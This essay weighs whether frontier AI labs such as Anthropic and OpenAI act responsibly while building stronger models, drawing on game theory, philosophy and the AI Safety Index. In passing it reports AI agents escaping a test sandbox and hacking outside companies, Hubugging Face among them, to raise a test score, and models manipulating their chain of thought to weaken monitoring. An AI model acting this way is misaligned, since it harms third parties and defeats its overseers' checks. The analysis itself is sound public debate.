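# Can a frontier AI lab be called responsible while it keeps building stronger models?

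## The frontier labs and the charge against them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. As of December 2026, three companies clearly qualify: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. A looser definition also includes Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI), which makes Grok. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are behind them. Some Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The Straits Times reported in *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* that there is worry in Washington that these open-weight models come close to the American ones at a fraction of the price.

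Senior people at several of these companies say that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity, and the companies keep building it. Anthropic is the most discussed case. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a company that would put safety first, and they argued early on that they had to build advanced models themselves to do safety work. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was limited mainly by the ability to run experiments on frontier models.

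### What it takes to build a stronger model

Models get stronger mostly through more computing power, or compute. Developers train a model by repeating one simple adjustment step a huge number of times. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is therefore "grown more than designed", and that nobody can fully describe how the finished system works. Better algorithms help too, but Pachocki regards them largely as discoveries made along the way, usually by labs that already have a lot of compute.

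AI itself is a newer factor. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. This leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems, which can then take over still more of it. Many in the field expect the process to end in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Pachocki says OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But he doubts that greatly speeding up is the right thing for researchers to do collectively.

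Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and goals match what its developers and users intend. Part of the work is getting a model to pursue the goal it is given. Pachocki considers it harder to get the model to hold to good principles in situations its trainers never foresaw, including ones where it believes nobody is watching. Trainers can reward good conduct only in the situations they thought of, and smarter systems keep encountering others.

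In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. The fear is not new, and people outside the labs share it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

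### The prisoner's dilemma

Some people who fear a technology hurry to build it anyway, and the usual explanation comes from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately, and neither can bind the other. Each does better by making the selfish choice whatever the other does, but if both make it, they end up worse off than if both had held back. Here is a version with two labs. The numbers are illustrative and run from 0 for the worst outcome to 4 for the best, and the first number in each cell is Lab A's.

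| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B slows, Lab A gets 3 by slowing too and 4 by racing, because racing wins it the market and the lead. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing too and 0 by slowing, because it loses its position and the dangerous system arrives anyway. Lab A therefore does better by racing whatever Lab B does. Lab B reasons the same way, so both labs race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing.

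A rule that binds both labs could make slowing the better choice for each, whatever the other does. If a regulator took 2 points from any lab that raced, a lab whose rival slows would get 2 points for racing and 3 for slowing. A lab whose rival races would get −1 for racing and 0 for slowing.

The 4 in the table may be too high, though, because it assumes that a lab gains by reaching superintelligence alone and first. A lab that expects an unaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, including its makers, should score that outcome much lower. If the score falls below 3, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma but a stag hunt, in which each lab prefers to slow down if it trusts the other to do the same, and the obstacle is distrust. So the more sincerely a lab holds its fears, the less well the standard excuse fits, unless it believes that its own superintelligence would be safe and the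 other lab's would not.

Many lab employees accept the standard version. In July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios reported that the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. By September, Nolan counted more than 1,300 signatories. Anthropic had asked in June for a globally coordinated way to pause.

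### The statements of September 2026

The argument became public after security incidents at both leading companies that summer. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment. They had then hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. About a week later Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during its own tests.

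In his essay, published on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This is narrower than a call to stop, since it concerns only maximum speed and allows some more time even at that speed. His reasons concerned OpenAI's main check on its models, which is to read their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works towards an answer. Pachocki reported that the company could rely on this check less and less, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing their reasoning down. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

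He also said the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI. OpenAI had paused some of its model development after the Hugging Face break-in, but Nolan reports that on 28 August, nine days before the essay appeared, it began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, then its best public model.

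Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, and had spent a total of about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a thread on X, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives" (Queally, 2026).

Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic understood it well, but believed that no one else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. In his view, no private company should take that gamble. Rushing through the alignment problem would require extraordinary confidence that no better path existed, and he believed that one did: agreements on pace between the American labs, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving model capabilities.

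Coxon called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and did not believe it was cutting corners (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected the pressure of a race to force any company to do so. He had worked there for only four months, which limits how much he could have seen. He left two months before his shares would have vested, so he had no obvious financial motive to praise Anthropic, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

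Resignations of this kind had happened before, but the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not leaving, surprised people. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at the company "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. In a follow-up that Queally also quotes, Hubinger said he thought the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was coming faster than the company had expected.

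Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, posted in a personal capacity that concern rises with seniority, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the situation as a trap and rejects the charge of hypocrisy. That seems right at least about Coxon and Hubinger, who agree about the danger and the lack of a plan but disagree about whether someone who knows about both should keep working at Anthropic.

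The US government was refusing the kind of rule that lab employees were asking for. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead in AI nothing else would matter. His argument is the prisoner's dilemma again, with countries in place of companies, and it depends on a prediction about Beijing. By November Bessent was describing a US–China dialogue on "super intelligence". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the dialogue covers methods of testing models and communication about serious incidents, with no commitment to slow down. The labs' own record on regulation is also mixed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside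 audits.

### Doubts about the extinction risk

Coxon's thread passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, because public anger about data centres had been building for months. Lichtenberg also points out that a large audience is not evidence that a claim is true.

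Hubinger's 10% is not a measurement either. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at effectively zero. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects to attaching percentages to an event whose probability nobody has a method of estimating. The estimates also change a good deal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* mentions one that fell from 40–50% to 5–8%, although the article argues against relaxing.

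The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts Coxon as a witness to what people inside the labs believe, but not that they know much about how extinction would happen. Even if machines became superintelligent and wanted to take over, he argues, someone would still have to explain how that would kill every human, and he has never seen anyone do so carefully. He adds that a decade of such talk has mostly made the frontier labs richer, because investors take it as a promise of power. Other sceptics doubt an earlier step in the argument. Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, told a Bloomberg columnist in Mint that there will be no sudden intelligence explosion, because bottlenecks on intelligence will take years to solve.

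The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety, a practical matter, from AI doom. He first criticizes "AI 2027", a 2025 forecast with an ending in which an AI kills all humans in 2030 with biological weapons. One of its co-authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

If the sceptics are right, "gambling with our lives" is a false description, and the charge against the labs loses much of its force. But their argument works only if the risk is very small. A 10% chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance still amounts to eight million. The objection that nobody has a method for arriving at 10% applies equally to an estimate of zero.

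A lesser charge still applies. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls the companies reckless even though he does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He objects specifically to agents with hacking tools and few safety checks that run unsupervised for days on models whose guardrails have been removed. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop work on these with almost no loss of revenue. The developers' own beliefs also matter, because someone who thinks an action has a one in ten chance of killing everybody and goes ahead can fairly be criticised even if the belief turns out to be wrong.

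Scepticism about the danger of AI also weakens the case for the labs. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun on two convictions of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: that powerful AI might destroy humanity, and that survival depends on his company building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do. Without the first conviction, there is little reason to hold the second. Amodei also hopes that Anthropic can bring the rest of the industry along with it if it leads, but that too matters most if the industry is heading somewhere dangerous.

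Critics argue that if a company believes its product could kill everyone and has no plan to prevent that, it acts irresponsibly by building a stronger version, however well it compares with its rivals. Defenders argue that rivals will build such systems anyway, so a careful company acts responsibly by staying at the front, where it can make the outcome less dangerous than if only careless companies were there.

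## What it means to call a lab responsible

Critics and defenders of frontier AI labs do not always mean the same thing by "responsible". Sometimes the word means that someone must answer for an outcome. An oil company responsible for a spill has to explain what happened, pay for the damage and take the blame. The word can also praise character. Parents who want a responsible babysitter want someone who will take good care of the children even when nobody is checking. It can also mean that conduct meets an acceptable standard. An inspector can report that a factory stores its chemicals responsibly without knowing anything about the owner's character.

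Philosophers writing about responsibility have mostly discussed answerability. In *Responsibility as a Virtue*, Williams (2008) instead treats it as a virtue of character, which organisations as well as individuals can show. In an earlier encyclopedia entry, *Responsibility* (2006), he wrote that we judge people and groups responsible by how seriously they take their responsibilities. Nicole Vincent, who draws on Williams, points out that calling someone responsible in this sense praises the whole person, whereas calling someone irresponsible may criticise only one act.

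A surgeon who attempts an operation that nobody yet knows how to perform may be thoroughly conscientious and still be doing something no hospital should allow. A factory owner who obeys every safety rule only for fear of lawsuits meets the standard of conduct without being virtuous. Both the surgeon and the factory owner would be answerable if someone died.

### Three verdicts on Anthropic

In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin asked publicly what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine things from the past year that troubled him. Dario Amodei replied at length. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reprinted the list and the reply with his own comments on both.

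Nobody in the exchange disputes that Anthropic is answerable for what it does. Amodei accepted responsibility for three of the nine items. One was a letter telling Congress that Claude's break-ins at outside organisations were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals; Anthropic later walked it back. The company accepts responsibility more generally in *Claude's Constitution*, its January 2026 document on the values and behaviour it wants its models to have: "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." In practice, though, being answerable requires somebody who can demand an answer and impose a consequence, as Congress can over a misleading letter but nobody could after human extinction.

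Whether Anthropic is conscientious depends partly on its motives, and the best evidence of those is what the company has given up. Amodei says its filters against biological weapons work are strict enough to block a lot of legitimate biology, and that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser ones. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in hacking. Amodei thinks this probably sacrificed much of a several-month lead. Mowshowitz agrees that such choices hurt the company and sees no scheme behind them, but he believes that other considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. If so, those choices are weak evidence of the company's character.

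Even a very conscientious lab may fall below an acceptable standard. Mowshowitz writes that a lab can be the best of the available alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks that if Anthropic's methods can solve the problems of AI safety, the company mainly needs to run its operations well, but if the problems are far too hard for those methods, the outlook is grim for everyone. On this account, whether a lab's work is acceptable depends on how hard alignment is, not on how sincere Amodei is. The same work by the same staff would be acceptable if alignment were easy and reckless if it were hard. Nobody knows how hard it is, so a fair standard has to judge a lab by the risk it had reason to expect when it acted, not by how things turn out.

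### People, decisions and the whole enterprise

Speakers also differ in whether they are judging a lab's people or what those people do together, and someone can think well of the people and condemn the work without contradiction. Jacob Coxon thought his colleagues at Anthropic understood the danger, and he did not think they were cutting corners, but he condemned what they were jointly doing.

Philosophers disagree about how far an action can be judged separately from the person who did it. Virtue ethics traditionally holds that assessing an action properly requires a view of the agent's virtues or vices. Opponents reply that people ordinarily judge actions without such a view, and that nothing is wrong with this. Luvisotto and Roessler, in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, defend the tradition and argue that the objection relies on a mistaken idea of character. When an action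 puts outsiders at risk, the opponents seem to have the stronger case, because people living next to a chemical plant can object to a leak without knowing anything about the manager. But character still matters for trust. Outsiders cannot check most of what a lab does, and a record of conscientiousness gives them some reason to believe that the parts they cannot see are in order.

A lab can also make a good decision within a bad enterprise. Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos looks right whatever one thinks of the company, because a model that is good at hacking should not go on general sale before the safeguards are ready. But training Mythos was a separate decision, and the arguments for the delay don't justify it. Four of Calvin's nine complaints are about the enterprise: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks, and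 heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that these are ordinary business. They are ordinary for a company that ought to be in that business, but Calvin questions whether Anthropic ought to be, so the answer can satisfy only someone who already accepts the enterprise.

Some people at Anthropic appear to infer that the company is good because its people are. The Week cites a Washington Post report in which a former employee says that many staff believe they are building AI to benefit all humanity, and therefore consider it "responsible" for the company to acquire more power. This is a poor argument even if the staff are as well-meaning as they think. The company may keep its power after they leave, and sincere people with a lot of power can do enormous damage if they are wrong.

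### More responsible than the others

A lab can be more responsible than its competitors without being responsible, just as one bridge can be safer than another and still be unsafe to cross. Praise for a lab often supports only the comparison. Coxon called Anthropic far and away the most responsible player compared with OpenAI and also said, without contradiction, that neither company was acting responsibly.

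Linguists call words such as "safe", "tall" and "responsible" gradable adjectives, because they place things on a scale. "Lab A is more responsible than lab B" means that A is higher on the scale than B, while "lab A is responsible" means that A reaches some threshold on it. The comparison doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't establish whether A is responsible.

In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005), Kennedy and McNally distinguish adjectives whose threshold depends on context from those whose threshold does not. Speakers apply "tall" and "expensive" relative to a comparison class, a set of similar things, so something is expensive if it costs more than the norm for that class. In their example, the Mars Pathfinder mission was not expensive for a space mission, but it was very expensive compared with other things named Pathfinder,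 which include compasses and mountain bikes. "Empty" does not depend on a comparison class in this way, since a theatre is empty if nobody is in it, however crowded other theatres are.

Suppose "responsible" is relative, like "tall", and means more careful than the average frontier lab. Then the most careful lab always counts as responsible, unless all the labs are equally careful. If three labs score 6, 4 and 2 out of 10 for care, the average is 4 and the top lab passes. If all three then halve their efforts, they score 3, 2 and 1, and the average falls to 2. The top lab still passes, although it is now less careful than the second-best lab used to be. With a fixed threshold of 5, the top lab would have passed at first and failed after the change.

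This reading still has some merit. In ordinary speech, people adjust the standard to the group being judged. "For a twelve-year-old, Mia is very responsible" is real praise, even though the speaker doesn't expect Mia to handle an adult's responsibilities. Because the technology is so new, what other developers manage to do is also some of the best evidence of how much care is possible. And customers, job applicants and legislators often have to choose among the labs that exist, so they need a ranking.

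The case for treating "responsible" like "safe" starts from how moral words behave. *The Scale Structure of Moral Adjectives* (Faroldi and Soria Ruiz, 2017) applies the tests that linguists use on "tall" and "full" to a number of moral words. They resemble "tall" in that someone can coherently say that animal testing for science is more ethical than animal testing for cosmetics but still not ethical. But naming a comparison class does not move their threshold the way it moves the threshold for "tall". "Generous for a miser" sounds odd and suggests that the person is not really generous. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz conclude that whether an act deserves a moral word depends on the values of the person judging it rather than on the other acts it might be compared with. "Responsible for an arms smuggler" sounds odd in the same way as "generous for a miser".

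A fixed threshold fits the purpose of the word "responsible" when other people's lives are at risk. Someone who may die in an accident wants to know whether the danger is acceptable, and the danger to them does not shrink because another company is creating a bigger one. People can still disagree about where the threshold is, so two people who rank the labs identically can disagree about whether the top one passes.

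I don't expect one reading of "responsible" to fit every use. Mia is held to a lower standard because a twelve-year-old cannot do what an adult can, but the smuggler is not, because he chose his profession and could leave it.

AI companies are run by adults who chose their line of work, so their case is closer to the smuggler's, except where a precaution is one that nobody could take. The comparative reading is better suited to judgements of character, because it makes sense to ask how well someone resisted pressure that others gave in to.

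Moral adjectives also have several dimensions, as "healthy" does. A person can have healthy blood pressure but unhealthy cholesterol. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz report that positive adjectives of this kind tend to require a pass on every dimension, while one failure is enough for the negative adjective. If "responsible" follows that pattern, a lab could have excellent biological safeguards and still be irresponsible because of how it lobbies. Amodei reasons differently. He says the costly precautions he lists "far outweigh" Calvin's complaints, as if all the items belonged in one sum. Adding them up is reasonable for small faults, since every organisation of several thousand people makes mistakes. It is much less reasonable for a serious fault. Superb surgeons, for example, do not make up for a hospital's contaminated blood supplies.

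Word choice can hide all this. Faroldi and Soria Ruiz notice that comparisons with negative words tend to suggest that the word applies to both parties. For example, saying that taking bribes is more despicable than paying them suggests that both are despicable. They doubt that the comparison strictly implies this, but the impression is strong. "OpenAI is more reckless than Anthropic" and "Anthropic is more responsible than OpenAI" rank the two companies the same way, but only the second sounds like a compliment to Anthropic.

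### If you build, build carefully

A conditional duty applies only if someone does a certain thing. "If you build advanced AI, build it carefully" is one, and nearly everyone in the debate accepts it. A lab that points to its testing and safeguards is showing that it takes this duty seriously. Whether the lab may build at all is a different question from whether it builds carefully, and a puzzle James Forrester published in 1984 shows how easily people confuse the two.

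Joaquin (2023) sets out the puzzle in eight steps in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. The left column below follows the original steps, and the right column applies them to a lab, using the critics' assumption that it ought not to build stronger models.

| Step | Smith | A lab |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smith ought not to murder Jones. | The lab ought not to build. |
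| 2 | It ought to be that if Smith murders Jones, he does it gently. | It ought to be that if the lab builds, it builds carefully. |
| 3 | So if Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently. | So if the lab builds, it ought to build carefully. |
| 4 | Smith does murder Jones. | The lab does build. |
| 5 | So Smith ought to murder Jones gently. | So the lab ought to build carefully. |
| 6 | If Smith murders Jones gently, he murders Jones. | If the lab builds carefully, it builds. |
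| 7 | So Smith ought to murder Jones. | So the lab ought to build. |
| 8 | Smith both ought and ought not to murder Jones. | The lab both ought and ought not to build. |

Each inference relies on a standard principle that looks harmless. Step 3 follows from step 2 because if it is obligatory that q holds whenever p does, and p is true, then q is obligatory. Step 7 uses the principle that when doing one thing implies doing another, an obligation to do the first creates an obligation to do the second, which here makes murder obligatory. Step 8 is a contradiction because whatever is obligatory must also be permissible, and step 1 forbids murder.

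Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Forrester suspected that the principle behind step 7 is at fault. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong blamed an ambiguity in the scope of "ought", which in step 5 may apply to the gentleness and not to the killing. Joaquin thinks the puzzle is badly formulated because obligations attach to instructions such as "stop", not to descriptions of what someone does. None of them thinks that Smith may murder Jones as long as he does it gently, and it is equally invalid to argue from "we are building carefully" to "we may build".

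The puzzle shows that evidence of carefulness cannot settle the dispute between critics and defenders. It does not prove that labs must not build, which critics assume in step 1. A defender who rejects that assumption can say that only the conditional duty applies. Critics still have a reason to take carefulness seriously, because a careless lab would break two duties and a careful one at most one. Somebody who thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI should not exist can therefore consistently want their safety teams to succeed.

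A lab can comply with "if you build, build carefully" either by building carefully or by not building. Suppose that building a superintelligence carefully requires at least a credible plan for aligning it. According to Evan Hubinger, Anthropic does not yet have one. If no lab can build a superintelligence carefully, the duty to build carefully amounts to a duty to wait. The labs can answer that the models they are training today are not superintelligences. That is true, but it becomes less reassuring as AI does more of the work of building the next models.

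### Saving one child of two

Defenders tend to see a careful lab as a kind of rescuer, who goes into a dangerous place because leaving it to others would be worse. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, takes a puzzle about rescuers from a 2017 paper by Joe Horton. Two children face a deadly threat, and a bystander can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing both arms, or save both children by making the same sacrifice.

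Doing nothing seems permissible, because people can hardly be obliged to give up their arms. Saving only one child seems wrong, because saving the other too would require no further sacrifice. If both are true, the bystander apparently ought to save neither child rather than just one. That cannot be right, since it would mean that someone willing to save a child should stay away. The pattern is older than Horton's paper. Jeff McMahan's chapter in *The Ethics of Giving* (2018) quotes a 1982 version by Derek Parfit, in which someone can save either one or both of a stranger's arms at the same great sacrifice.

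Horton's solution is that willingness changes what the bystander owes. Someone who is prepared to give up their arms to save one child can no longer use that loss as an excuse for not saving two. They ought to save both, and if they won't, they ought to save one. Someone who is unwilling to make the sacrifice may still do nothing.

Pummer finds two difficulties with this view. If being willing to make a sacrifice always creates a duty to make it, nobody who makes one for others goes beyond the call of duty. The view also seems to treat selfish people too leniently. If two people both keep their arms, only the one who was willing to lose them has done wrong.

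Pummer rejects a different step, the assumption that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, a person who has ruled out everything else ought to take the permissible one. In his counterexample, someone can press one button to save a hundred children, or a second button to save the same hundred and also another child's foot. Pressing either button drops the rescuer into a pit of red-hot coals. Doing nothing is permissible, and pressing the first button is wrong because it needlessly lets a child lose a foot. Yet it would be absurd to tell someone who will not press the second button that they must therefore let a hundred children die. Pummer instead proposes a conditional permission, under which a rescuer who is not going to do the best thing may do the next best. Muñoz's *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* offers another solution, in which what makes an act right has several dimensions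 and depends on how the act compares with the alternatives.

For a lab in the bystander's place, staying out of AI corresponds to doing nothing, building with partial care to saving one child, and building with all the care available at the same cost to saving both. A lab that does some good can therefore be open to blame that a firm that never entered AI avoids. A bakery has no duty to make AI safe, but a lab that already has the models, researchers and money can't use that excuse for leaving out a precaution that would cost it almost nothing. Cal Newport makes this kind of complaint about unsupervised hacking agents, which he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could give up with almost no loss of revenue.

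However, the blame is for the missing precaution. If Pummer is right, critics who show that a lab does less than it should still need a separate argument that it should have stayed out.

The analogy is also imperfect. Extra care usually requires a lab to give something up, as the biological filters and the Mythos delay did, and when the sacrifice is large, critics have to argue about how much a company must give up. More importantly, nobody in the rescue case is worse off because the bystander came along, whereas a lab that trains a more powerful model may be adding to the danger. If it is, blaming the lab and not the bakery involves no paradox, because the bakery has avoided doing harm. The puzzle matters most for people who believe the lab is a rescuer, because it shows that even a rescuer can do wrong by helping less than it easily could.

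Horton's solution would also support holding labs that claim a special responsibility to a higher standard. Amodei says Anthropic's strategy is to show that the technology can be built responsibly, so that the whole industry has to improve. A company that advertises its willingness to make large sacrifices for safety cannot easily use the size of those sacrifices as an excuse later. But Pummer's objection about selfish people is fairly strong here. If a lab's own claims set its standard, a lab could lower that standard by never claiming to care about safety. A model too dangerous to be acceptable from a lab that claimed to care would then be acceptable from one that didn't. The minimum standard therefore has to be the same for every lab that creates the same risk.

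A lab can take on duties above that minimum by saying it is careful. Researchers join it, customers buy from it and legislators listen to it partly because of that claim, so it owes them the care they relied on and honesty about where it falls short. Amodei seems to accept at least the scrutiny. He told Calvin that something would be wrong if a company as big as Anthropic did not face harsh criticism nearly every day.

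### Duties when others do not do theirs

Defenders object to fixed standards in general, drawing on what philosophers call non-ideal theory. Ideal theory is about how people should behave if everyone is going to comply, while non-ideal theory is about what someone owes when others are not doing their part. Those obligations can differ a great deal. If everyone pays their taxes, an honest shopkeeper should pay in full. It is less obvious what an honest shopkeeper who wants to stay in business should do when every competitor evades taxes and the police collect bribes.

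A single lab cannot make its rivals slow down, create a regulator or sign a treaty with China. If a standard for responsible development requires all that, no lab can meet it. Defenders of the labs say such a standard guides no one, because the most careful lab fails it along with the most careless, and neither has a reason to improve.

The objection is sound against demands of that kind, but it fails against the demand not to build, which any company can meet and nearly all do. A lab may be unable to meet that standard and stay at the frontier. Similarly, a mining company might find that it can't work a certain seam profitably without killing miners, but that wouldn't make the safety standard too strict. Defenders then have to argue that leaving the frontier would do no good because someone worse would take the lab's place. This is the replacement argument, and it needs its own evidence.

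A standard that everyone fails can still give guidance. Pummer notes that conditional duties guide people who are not going to do some of the things open to them, including people who are not going to do what they ought to do. A critic can hold that no company should be building superintelligence now, and also that any company that does so anyway should test its models properly, report accidents and support a limit that binds every competing lab at once.

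Non-ideal theory also requires a company whose excuse is that others will not cooperate to make a serious effort to get them to. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, than the state eventually passed. In June 2026 he publicly called for the government to have the power to block model releases, which was still an unpopular position. But Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked that autumn, would have overridden a good deal of state law. Mowshowitz found the bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, and did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei agreed that the bill was among the things the company could have handled better.

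### The admission in Claude's constitution

Anthropic makes the non-ideal argument about itself in Claude's constitution, a document written mainly for Claude. In a section on Claude's wellbeing, it writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and more careful attention to whether AI systems have interests that count morally. The company describes its strategy as a bet that it is better to take part in AI development and try to shape it than to abstain. It adds that what it calls a nonideal environment affects its efforts to do right by Claude and by the rest of the world.

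In Claude's constitution, Anthropic concedes that AI is being developed less cautiously than it should be. It includes itself in this, saying that it is not creating Claude as an idealised actor would in an idealised world. Anyone who defends the company by saying that its current level of caution is adequate is therefore claiming more than Anthropic does. Anthropic also acknowledges that many good, wise and reasonable people disagree with its strategy.

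Anthropic is not conceding that it is acting wrongly when it compares itself with another civilisation rather than another company. Someone can do the best thing available in a bad situation and have nothing to regret. An army doctor who amputates without anaesthetic falls far short of good medicine but may still be acting perfectly well. The analogy is limited, though, because the doctor did not help to start the war. Anthropic competes in the race it describes and is part of the nonideal environment that OpenAI and Google face.

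Anthropic's constitution gives competition, limited time and resources, and scientific immaturity as examples of what makes the environment nonideal. Of these, only competition is clearly the doing of others. Even the wisest civilisation would face scientific immaturity, which is a reason for any civilisation to go slowly. The constitution also says that a wiser civilisation would have less commercial pressure. Anthropic added to that pressure in November 2026, when it raised $81 billion from public investors, who will expect a return. This may have been worthwhile by the company's own reasoning, since the constitution describes commercial success as central to its mission because it pays for research on frontier models and brings influence over policy and industry norms.

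The passage ends with an apology that is narrower than the admission. If Claude's interests turn out to count morally, Anthropic apologises for any costs to Claude that it is contributing to unnecessarily. The apology doesn't cover costs that the strategy makes necessary. The case for calling those costs necessary depends on Anthropic's explanation, near the start of the document, of why a company that fears AI should build it. That explanation holds "if powerful AI is coming regardless".

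## Judging a lab against its rivals or against a fixed standard

A school can give an A to the top tenth of pupils in an exam, however little they know, or to every pupil who scores at least 80%. Institutions that judge dangerous work must likewise choose between a comparative verdict and a fixed-standard one. A fixed standard can still become stricter as models become more dangerous, but it can't become laxer just because other labs have got worse.

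### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades for AI companies come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July using evidence collected up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed later that summer.

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means preparedness for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The graders were seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. They graded the domains they knew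 about and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0. The reviewers graded companies against written descriptions of what each grade required, rather than against one another.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
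| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic ranks first, two grade points ahead of xAI, but gets a D+ for existential safety, the domain closest to the charge that the labs are gambling with people's lives. On the institute's scale, a D in that domain means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans for alignment and control. An A requires quantitative safeguards, and the institute found no public plan from Anthropic or OpenAI that quantifies the risk of losing control. Someone could cite the same grades to call Anthropic the most responsible of the nine labs or to call it badly unprepared.

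The overall grade makes the second verdict seem milder because it averages the domain grades. If Anthropic had scored zero for existential safety, its average would have fallen by only about 0.2, to roughly 2.4, which is still a C+. The existential safety grade is more useful to anyone who thinks good marks elsewhere cannot make up for a serious fault.

The reviewers also seem to have graded the companies partly against one another. On the grading scale, an F means that a company has no credible strategy or increases catastrophic risk. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three, and several described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement". These companies avoided an F because they had done more safety research than the rest and had supported outside researchers. Reviewers who applied the scale more strictly could have given all nine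 companies an F.

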